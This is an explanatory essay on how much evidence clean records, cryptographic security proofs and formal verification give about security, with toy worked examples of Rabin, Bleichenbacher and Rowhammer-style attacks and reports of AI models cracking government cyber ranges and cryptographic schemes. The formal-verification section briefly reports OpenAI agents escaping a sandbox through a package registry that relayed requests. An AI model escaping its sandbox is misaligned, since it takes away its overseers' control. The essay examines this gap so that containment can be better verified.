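Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independent trials can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Suppose a program handles 1,000 demands a day and fails on all of them on 29 February. After three clean years it has passed more than a million demands, and the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in a million. But its long-run failure rate is about 1 in 1,500. The million demands covered only three years of dates, which did not include a 29 February. Salako and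 Zhao's method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

The newest result, from August 2026, concerns records that omit the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can err by intervening when there is no danger or by failing to intervene when there is. As long as the monitor makes neither error, a log that doesn't distinguish between them supports the same confidence as one that does.

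After one mistake, the level of detail in the log can determine whether confidence is recoverable. A sceptic may believe that a good monitor would almost never raise a false alarm, and that nearly all of its few errors would be missed dangers. For this sceptic, one false alarm is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad, and no later run of successes can restore the lost confidence. If the log records only "a failure", the sceptic can't tell which kind of error occurred, and even a cautious calculation suggests that a finite number of clean decisions would restore confidence. Recovery is also possible with the detailed log if there is evidence that even a good monitor makes both kinds of error at or above some minimum rate.

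Salako and Muhammad also describe a practical response to the shortage of evidence. A company puts a few vehicles on the road, limits their exposure, and expands the fleet as its clean record grows, so it doesn't have to claim a very low failure rate before it has begun to collect evidence. Other members of the school call this "confidence bootstrapping".

### Why attackers are different

All these calculations assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for weather, passengers or honest customers, but attackers look for the inputs that make a system fail.

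If the bank's login page handles a million customers without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 in a million for customers like these. But none of them typed a fragment of database language in place of a password. If the page mishandles such input, a thief who knows this can type it every time, and for him the failure rate is 100 percent. Anyone who can change a computer's clock can trigger a leap-day fault without waiting for 29 February. The faults that caused an error once in 5,000 years of ordinary running were almost harmless as accidents, but an attacker who found one might be able to trigger it at will.

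Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to test in one environment and predict failures in another. An attacker creates a new environment, so more years without failures among honest customers do little to reduce the doubt about what the attacker will find.

A better test uses people or machines that are trying to break in. But attackers improve, sometimes abruptly.

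### The Zero Energy tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. An early one, The Last Ones, took 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, the next best model had never finished but had completed 16 steps on average. A record that listed only successful break-ins would not have shown that this model was getting halfway. A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both networks AISI was using at the time.

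AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no planted way in. The attacker's goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research department's chief administrator account. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

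On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts its cost at about $50.

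The arithmetic behind the rule of three shows how little one model's record had to do with the other's. Suppose Sol's failures also came from 12 independent attempts. Because 12 trials are too few for the approximation, we solve $(1-p)^{12} = 0.05$ exactly, which puts Sol's chance of success below about 22 percent with 95 percent confidence. The same calculation applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes puts its chance above about 78 percent. Both bounds are sound, but each applies only to one model under the test's conditions.

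The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, that one of Windows's defences for stored passwords was off, and that the software lacked recent security updates. A router setup mistake also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as cautioning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many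 real ones.

These reservations affect what we can conclude from the test about real companies more than what we can conclude about clean records. The network's builders knew of no way in and had not noticed the mistake in the router. Real networks can contain similar mistakes.

AI models have also found unknown flaws in software that people use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it in an exercise with recently disclosed flaws, and the model found two more that had not been disclosed. In a separate test, it gained full control of an operating system with strengthened defences by combining several flaws, SecurityWeek reported. A flaw that an attacker finds in finished software was already there while the software built up its clean record, like the error that a manual audit found in Suricata after years of automated testing.

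*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, called "Elite". The Elite targets' clean record against both models is better evidence of security than a clean record against Sol alone, because Astra is much stronger.

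### What a record against attackers is worth

The formula for the probability of perfection also works for attacks. Let $q$ be the initial belief that a system has no exploit, and replace $p$ with $d$, the chance that one attacker would find an exploit if there were one. After $n$ attackers have failed, the belief that no exploit exists is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-d)^n}$$

The bank's outside tester missed an existing exploit one time in four, so $d = 3/4$. With $n = 1$ and $q = 80$ percent, the formula gives 94 percent, as before.

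Attackers' skill can matter much more than their number. Suppose the security officer starts out 50 percent confident that the system is secure. If 100 attackers fail, and each had a 1 percent chance of finding an exploit if there was one, her confidence rises to 73 percent. If ten attackers fail, and each had a 50 percent chance, it rises to 99.9 percent. These figures hold only if the attackers search independently. Ten attackers who all use the same method may provide little more evidence than one.

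In practice $d$ is hard to estimate. One way is to plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the attackers find, but they may be worse at finding kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant. Zero Energy provided an unplanned measurement, because it contained a way in that Sol never found. Sol's $d$ was therefore low for a network like this one, and Sol's failures were weak evidence that no exploit existed.

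They were much better evidence for a narrower claim, that attackers no more capable than Sol would probably fail under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's success does not refute that claim, but the claim matters less once stronger attackers are available for $168 a run. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organizations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

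## What does a cryptographic security proof establish?

Few systems attract enough capable attackers for failed attacks to be strong evidence of security. Cryptographers therefore design a system so that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have tried and failed to solve for decades. The experts' failure is then evidence that the system is secure. Cryptographers call the proof that breaking the system would solve the problem a *reduction*, and this is usually what people mean when they call a cipher "provably secure".

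### Rabin's scheme

Rabin gave one of the earliest reductions in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979). Each user of his scheme picks two large primes, $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $n$ and keeps the primes secret. In the simplest version, anyone can encrypt a message for that user by writing it as a number below $n$, squaring it and sending the remainder after division by $n$. The user decrypts by finding a square root, meaning a number whose square leaves that remainder.

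The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, but 7 and 11 are enough to show the method, with $n = 77$. The message 10 has the square 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Three other numbers below 77 also have squares that leave 23.

| Root of 23 | Remainder after dividing by 7 | Remainder after dividing by 11 | Difference from 10 | Greatest common divisor of the difference and 77 |
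|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 77 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 7 |
| 67 | 4 | 1 | 57 | 1 |

The user knows the primes, so they can find these roots by working with 7 and 11 separately. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, whose square roots modulo 7 are 3 and 4. Dividing 23 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1, whose square roots modulo 11 are 1 and 10. Pairing each root from the first set with each from the second gives the four rows of the table, and fast methods can do the same with enormous primes. The user must then pick out the right root, for instance by checking which one reads as a sensible message.

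Two roots can also reveal the primes to someone who doesn't know them. Both 10 and 45 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but they leave different remainders when divided by 11. Their difference, 35, is therefore a multiple of 7 but not of 11, so the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. Euclid's method finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Suppose somebody had a program that broke the scheme by finding one square root of any ciphertext. Its owner could factor $n$ as follows.

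1. Pick a random number $k$ below $n$ and square it.
2. Give the program the remainder, and receive a root $r$.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of $k - r$ and $n$.

If $k$ is 10, the roots 32 and 45 give the primes, while 10 and 67 give nothing useful. The program receives only 23, which is the same for all four possible values of $k$, so its answer is useful half the time. Finding the primes takes two attempts on average.

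Rabin extended the result to programs that succeed on only a small fraction of ciphertexts. If a program takes an hour and works one time in a thousand, its owner can factor $n$ in about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. The extension matters because a forger doesn't need to forge every signature and can search by computer for a payment order that is among the easy cases.

### What the proof leaves to assumption

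Rabin proved that breaking his scheme is as hard as factoring $n$, but he assumed that factoring is hard. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, points out that cryptographers don't know how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the way they need. The assumption about factoring is false for an attacker with a large enough quantum computer, because Peter Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers quickly on such a machine.

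RSA, a 1977 scheme used much more widely than Rabin's, has a weaker connection to factoring. The sender raises the message $M$ to a public power $e$ and sends the remainder after dividing by $N$, which is again a product of two primes. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) defines the RSA problem as recovering $M$ from the ciphertext and the public key. Anyone who can factor $N$ can solve this problem, but Rabin noted that it might also be solvable without factoring.

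Reductions also differ in how much security they guarantee. In Damgård's description, if an attacker can break the system in time $T$, someone can solve the underlying problem in time $f(T)$. Suppose the problem takes at least $2^{80}$ steps, which would take a computer doing a trillion steps a second about 38,000 years. If $f(T)$ is roughly $T$, an attack must take about that long too. But if $f(T) = T^2$, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes $2^{40}$ steps, which would take the same computer about a second. An attack that fast may not exist, but the proof doesn't rule it out unless the designers choose much larger keys.

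### How the reduction becomes an attack

The program in Rabin's proof is hypothetical, but the user who holds the primes can find square roots. Suppose an attacker squares 10 modulo 77, sends the user the result, 23, as if it were an ordinary ciphertext, and sees the decryption. If the user's software returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, finds that 35 and 77 share the divisor 7, and can read all the user's messages from then on. If it returns 10 or 67, he tries again with another number.

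Cryptographers call this a *chosen-ciphertext attack*. According to MIRI's essay, Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, pointed out that Rabin's scheme was vulnerable to it soon after the scheme appeared. The attack uses the calculation in Rabin's proof, with the user in place of the hypothetical program. The proof is still correct, but the threat model was too narrow. It covered attackers who knew $n$ and had seen some ciphertexts, but not attackers who could get the user to decrypt ciphertexts of their choice.

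Rabin had noticed a similar danger in signatures, which also require finding a square root. In his scheme, the signer adds a random suffix of perhaps 60 bits to each message and scrambles the result before taking the root, so an attacker who asks for a signature cannot control the number whose root he receives.

### Error messages and power use

An attacker may need much less information than a full decryption. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke PKCS#1, an early standard for RSA encryption, using only the error messages returned when a decrypted message was not in the required format.

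The attack uses the fact that multiplying the RSA ciphertext of $M$ by $s^e$, for any number $s$, gives a ciphertext that decrypts to the remainder of $sM$ on division by $N$. Suppose that $N$ is 77, that properly formatted messages are the numbers from 20 to 29, and that the attacker intercepts the ciphertext of 26. He first tries $s = 4$. The server decrypts the result to 27, the remainder of 104, and reports no error. Only 25 and 26 of the ten possible messages would have passed, so he has excluded the other eight. He then tries $s = 10$, which would give 19 and an error if the message were 25, but 29 if it were 26. The server reports no error, so he knows the message is 26, without having factored 77 or learned the secret key.

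Damgård argues that a reduction would have ruled out Bleichenbacher's attack, because it would have turned any successful attack on the protocol into a way of solving the RSA problem, which Bleichenbacher's method did not help solve. This is right only if the proof's threat model includes the error messages. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes how, in 2001, James Manger attacked a version of OAEP, a later way of formatting RSA messages that did have a security proof, by using the wording of the error messages or the time the server took to reject a ciphertext.

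Security proofs for SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, have repeatedly relied on simplifications that attackers could exploit. A 2001 proof covered the way TLS combined encryption with a check against tampering, but not the padding that fills up the last block of a message. Two years later, researchers used the padding to recover parts of messages. TLS 1.1 made it harder to tell why a message had been rejected, and a 2011 proof showed that it was secure if attackers could not learn the reason. In 2013, researchers showed that attackers could infer the reason from tiny differences in timing. The current version, from 2018, dropped the mode of encryption that needed the padding.

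Attackers can also use measurements of a device's power consumption, its radiation or the time it takes, in what are called *side-channel attacks*. If a chip does an extra step whenever a bit of the secret key is 1, its power use may reveal the key. Designers can add a dummy step whenever the bit is 0, so that the two cases look alike. But Koblitz and Menezes explain that this may help an attacker who can make the chip malfunction at a chosen moment. A fault during a dummy step doesn't change the output, so the attacker can infer from an unchanged output that the bit is 0.

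Some researchers have tried to include all such leaks in the threat model by assuming a limit on them, for example that no more than half the key ever leaks. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless. They argue that the amount leaked depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker can get, and that nobody can guarantee every attack will stay within the limit.

### The evidence that factoring is hard

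People believe factoring is hard because many have looked for a fast method and nobody has published one for ordinary computers. This evidence is empirical, like a system's record of withstanding attacks, but researchers track it unusually well by factoring ever larger numbers from a public list of challenges that dates from 1991. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored an 829-bit number using the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, explained that such records help cryptographers decide how long keys should be.

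That record stood until September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* describes how Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number for about $414,000 in computing time. AI coding agents helped him adapt existing software to graphics chips, but he used a known algorithm. Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number using the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

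Keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at about $2^{74}$ steps, and the usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is $2^{112}$, so breaking the longer key should take about 270 billion times as much work. The records are consistent with the assumption, since they came from making a known method more efficient, but a new method could suddenly invalidate the estimate.

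The RSA problem has resisted attack less well than factoring. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) showed that an attacker can solve it with less computation than factoring requires if he first gets the key's owner to apply the secret key to a great many numbers he chooses. In 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy carried out an attack of this kind on a 1,024-bit key. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that it took 1,380 core-years, against at least 500,000 for factoring the same key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the estimated work for 2,048-bit keys falls from $2^{112}$ to $2^{90}$.

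Most software prevents outsiders from using a key in this way by adding padding to a message before signing it. But in November, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had made the best known attack on 1,024-bit signatures with fixed padding 1,600 times faster. Such padding adds no protection if the attacker controls at least about half of the signed block. Rabin's caution about RSA in 1979 was justified, at least for attackers with this kind of access.

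### Assumptions that failed

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind an encryption scheme called SIKE. It uses a huge network in which each point is an elliptic curve, a mathematical object that other ciphers also use. Each party takes a secret walk through the network, and an attacker who sees where the walks end is not supposed to be able to retrace them. By July 2022 SIKE was one of four schemes still under consideration in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reports that two researchers announced at the end of that month that they had broken SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Others soon reduced the time to minutes.

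Eleven years without a break was weak evidence of security. Suppose a cryptographer starts out 50 percent sure that a problem is hard, and that a year of research has a 5 percent chance of finding a fast method of solving it if one exists. By the formula for failed attackers, eleven years without success raise her confidence only to about 64 percent. RSA was invented 49 years ago. If many more people work on a problem and the yearly chance is 20 percent, that many years without success raise her confidence above 99.99 percent. The starting confidence and yearly chances are made up, and the calculation treats each year's attempts as independent.

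Researchers have hardly studied some assumptions. Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which problems behind security proofs turned out to be much easier than cryptographers had thought. One scheme's designers claimed that recovering a key would take $2^{128}$ steps, but it took a few seconds. Another problem, which Claus Schnorr described in 2001, was not broken until 2021. Koblitz and Menezes argue that researchers have little incentive to work on a problem that matters only because one proof mentions it. Someone who solves it may not even have broken the protocol, and the protocol's promoters can publish a new proof with a slightly different assumption. Researchers have a better reason to try to break Rabin's scheme, because breaking it is equivalent to factoring.

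AI has changed how quickly people can search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST competition. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker who could find one in the structure HAWK used. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, and HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme.

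On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, this time on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, had warned that decades of failed attacks on lattices mostly used ordinary computers, and that researchers had studied quantum attacks much less. The main new result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices, and its central claims have formal proofs in Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

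The attack does not threaten the key sizes people use. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that, according to a review group of cryptographers, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack gains on older methods only as the structured blocks grow, and the two standards fix the block size at 256 and add more blocks instead of enlarging them. The article also mentions new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture theorists had relied on for years about how hard certain logic problems are.

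The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. Evidence about an assumption should change confidence in it even when no system is broken. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that only attempts to break it by people with the best tools would make us trust cryptography more. The review group recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly.

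### The dispute over "provable security"

In *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes opened a long dispute by arguing that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often makes papers in the field confusing and misleading. In their 2019 survey, they call "provable security" an oxymoron. They observe that most people take a proved theorem as settled and don't expect to understand the proof. Practitioners may then overlook the theorem's assumptions, and researchers may see no point in studying the protocol further. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", because an educated outsider might feel able to question an argument. They also complain that published security proofs often contain errors.

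A security proof can miss an attack if it models a protocol differently from how devices run it, as happened with Bluetooth. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a key by sending each other points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and their owner confirms that both display the same six-digit code. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could replace the second coordinate of both points with zero. The codes still matched, because the devices computed them from the first coordinates only. One time in four, both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the intruder knew. Lindell had treated each point as a single object and assumed that the code was computed from all of it, so in his version the codes would have differed and the owner would have noticed.

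Damgård also finds the phrase misleading and prefers "security reduction". He disagrees with Koblitz and Menezes about how to design systems. They complain that designers add complications just to make a proof work. He replies that an added complication may be what stops an attack nobody has thought of, and that a design which merely looks natural gives no such assurance. Even a reduction too loose to help in choosing key sizes shows that no attack within the threat model can avoid the hard problem altogether. In his experience, most design errors lead to attacks that do avoid it.

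Koblitz and Menezes accept part of this. They write that proofs force authors to be precise and let testers concentrate on what the proof doesn't cover, and that an obstacle in a proof can point to a real weakness. They also give examples of changes that helped the proof but made the system less secure. Researchers designed one variant of RSA signatures so that its proof wouldn't need an idealized assumption about scrambling functions. In that variant, a thief can create his own key under which someone else's signature is valid, and so claim the winnings from that person's signed lottery ticket. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent don't have this flaw. Such cases are a reason not to change a design only to obtain a proof, but they don't show that a design without a proof would be safer.

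Encryption with a security proof is sometimes too inconvenient for users to adopt. Damgård considers an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into one computer after another, using what he reads on each to choose the next. When Damgård wrote, nobody had proved that ordinary encryption still protects the computers the attacker never reaches, though it seems obvious that it does. A special kind of encryption has been proved secure against this attack, but the known versions need extra exchanges between sender and receiver and new keys for every message. Most practitioners use ordinary encryption, and Damgård sees nothing wrong with that as long as they understand that an attack may exist.

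## What does formally verified software leave unproved?

A security reduction is about a design, and programmers can still make mistakes when they turn that design into software. To rule these out, engineers use *formal verification*, which means writing a formal proof that the program itself meets a specification. The proof protects a real system only if several assumptions it doesn't prove are also true.

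### How a finite proof covers every run

Most proofs about larger programs rely on an invariant, as the proof about the login page's password counter did. Kang and Kim add that the invariant must rule out any violation of the specification. An engineer can check all of this by examining individual states and steps in the code, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs.

Suppose one of the bank's cash machines pays out £20 notes one at a time and must never give a customer more than £100 in a day. Its program keeps a count in pounds for each customer and resets it to 0 at midnight. When a customer asks for a note, the program refuses if the count is exactly 100. Otherwise it pays out a note and adds 20 to the count.

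The count never exceeds 100, but "the count is at most 100" does not work as the invariant, because a step could make it false. If the count were 90, the program would pay out another note and raise it to 110. The count can never be 90, so the engineer can exclude this case with a stronger invariant, such as "the count is a multiple of 20 and at most 100". This is true at the start, when the count is 0. A multiple of 20 below 100 is at most 80, so adding 20 gives another multiple of 20 that is at most 100. Once the count reaches 100, it stays there until midnight. Much of the work of verifying real software is finding invariants strong enough that every step preserves them.

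### How a thief could still empty the machine

The proof about the cash machine is correct, but Kang and Kim's four conditions for relying on a proof show what could still go wrong.

Formal verification depends on the proof checker accepting only valid proofs. The checker is also a program and can have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several that could have let its kernel, the part that checks proofs, accept invalid ones.

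The theory in which the engineers write the proof must be free of contradictions, because a contradictory theory proves every statement. Kang and Kim show that this is also enough to guarantee that a proved security claim is true. Suppose a theory proved that the machine never pays out too much, but some sequence of requests made it do so. Writing out that sequence step by step would prove that the machine does pay out too much. The theory would then prove both statements, so it would be contradictory.

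By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic to verify software can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then people must trust the stronger theory. Kang and Kim cite no safety proof that failed because its underlying theory was inconsistent, and they consider the dependence on consistency worth accepting. The theory's consistency is a single claim that mathematicians have studied for a century, whereas every new program needs a new security claim.

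The specification must express what people want. The bank's specification only limits what each machine pays out, so a thief with a stolen card could take £100 from every machine in the city. Mathematicians face the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics, many of them with Lean proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the statement in the file is a theorem, but somebody has to read the definitions to check that it is the intended theorem. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue of these formal proofs listed its own review status as unchecked.

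Finally, the real system must behave like the model in the proof. In the model, only the program can change the count. But in some memory chips, an attacker can flip a bit by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, a technique called Rowhammer. In binary, 80 and 81 differ only in their last bit. If an attacker changes a count of 80 to 81, the next notes raise it to 101, 121 and 141. It never equals 100, so the machine keeps paying out until midnight or until it is empty. A program that refused at any count of 100 or more would have stopped this particular attack. But the two programs behave identically in the model, so the proof gives no reason to prefer that one.

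The sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026 had a gap of this kind. In its tests, OpenAI treated the package registry as a way for programs to download software, but the registry in use could also send requests to other servers on the agents' behalf. Kang and Kim point out that a valid proof about the sandbox as OpenAI had modelled it would not have prevented the escape.

### seL4 and the fine print

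The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its code meets its specification. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, counted more than 8,300 web pages in Google's index that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which doesn't help a customer who first reads it after a disaster. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

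In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, Murray's team finished a further proof, meant to show that seL4 could stop separate programs from passing information to each other through stored data. The team warned that the proof would not cover a processor register that the kernel never reads. If somebody adapted seL4 to a new processor and forgot to clear such a register when switching programs, one program could leave a message there for the next.

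Within a month, Anna Lyons discovered that seL4 already had a leak like this, on the processor for which the team had verified it. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state that programs use to coordinate access to memory. The model of the processor omitted this state because the kernel never used it. Researchers then began a proof about a much more detailed model to find out whether the kernel had failed to clear anything else.

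Murray and van Oorschot give another example involving Spectre, a flaw in many modern processors that became public in January 2018. They consider a two-line program that reads item $i$ of a list only if $i$ is less than the list's length. An engineer might prove that running it can change only the parts of the cache, the processor's fast memory, that correspond to $i$, the list and the result. But processors save time by predicting the outcome of a test and working ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards that work, but it may already have read something beyond the end of the list and left a trace in the cache. An attacker can detect the trace by timing later reads.

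The engineer's proof would still be valid, because it is about a model in which processors don't guess. Adding guesses to the model would close this gap, but another feature that nobody has modelled may cause the next one.

Verification still makes an attacker's job harder. Gerwin Klein, who worked on the 2009 proof, wrote that it takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so people looking for weaknesses can concentrate on the proof's assumptions. The American military research agency DARPA hired experts to attack real systems, including a crewed helicopter, that contained seL4 and other verified components. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the verified components held up.

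Proving a system secure can also require changing it. The 2012 proof applies only if the system turns off interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention, so programs must keep checking each device instead. Two researchers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added an extra message to it so that standard proof techniques would work. Murray and van Oorschot ask whether that message stops any real attack or only makes the proof easier, and they say the proof doesn't settle this. They found almost no research on how far the changes made to verified systems for the sake of a proof overlap with those that stop attacks.

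### Bugs in verified programs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each designed to run across several computers. Some bugs crashed servers, others gave users wrong results, and others invalidated the verification itself. All of them arose because the verified parts relied on false assumptions.

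*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, mentions bugs where verified code meets unverified code, such as the operating system that sends its network messages. It also mentions mistakes in specifications and in the use of verification tools. For example, a specification may leave open whether a request that arrives twice can take effect twice. A payment program could then meet its specification and still charge a customer twice.

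We can't tell from the 16 bugs whether verification made these systems more reliable than ordinary ones. A 2011 study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, offers a better comparison. Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, which writes random programs in the language C. If the same program gives different answers when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Studies of this kind have found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers. Yang's team also tested CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the team found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages, but did find some in its unverified front end, which first reads the source code.

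The post describes a similar result from 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. On its own, this is a weak requirement, since a program that left the data unchanged would also meet it. Other proofs cover the details of the compression format.

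The post's author told a Claude agent to find bugs in the program, but first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs and found two flaws, both outside what the proofs covered.

- The part of lean-zip that opens archives had no proofs at all. It read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and asked for that much memory without checking whether the archive was that large. A 156-byte archive that claimed to contain several billion gigabytes made the program crash.
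- The other flaw was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes, but it calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after $2^{64}-1$. If a header gives the size as $2^{64}-1$, the sum comes out as 23. The program then tries to read a huge amount of data into a space of 23 bytes, and anything that doesn't fit overwrites other memory.

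The runtime flaw affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. Both attacks used the same unverified part of lean-zip, so checking the claimed size against the archive's real size would have blocked them.

The agent found no memory errors in the rest of lean-zip. This is partly due to the proofs and partly due to Lean itself, whose rules prevent many such errors in any program written in it. But the contrast between verified and unverified code is the same as in CompCert, and this time the attackers included a capable AI model as well as a random generator.

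### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few programs were formally verified because writing the proofs took so much expert labour. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme, Safeguarded AI, to make verification practical on a much larger scale. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialized AI for this. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped that part because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

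The lean-zip project supports that judgement, at least for a program of moderate size. But Ammann, the programme's current director, writes that the effort needed to prove a system correct has historically grown steeply with its size. The programme is now building tools that would let large numbers of AI agents work on proofs together, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

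When AI writes the proofs, people can spend their time on what a proof checker cannot judge. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine both by showing surprising consequences and counterexamples. The flaws in lean-zip suggest that people should also check which parts of a program have no specification.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

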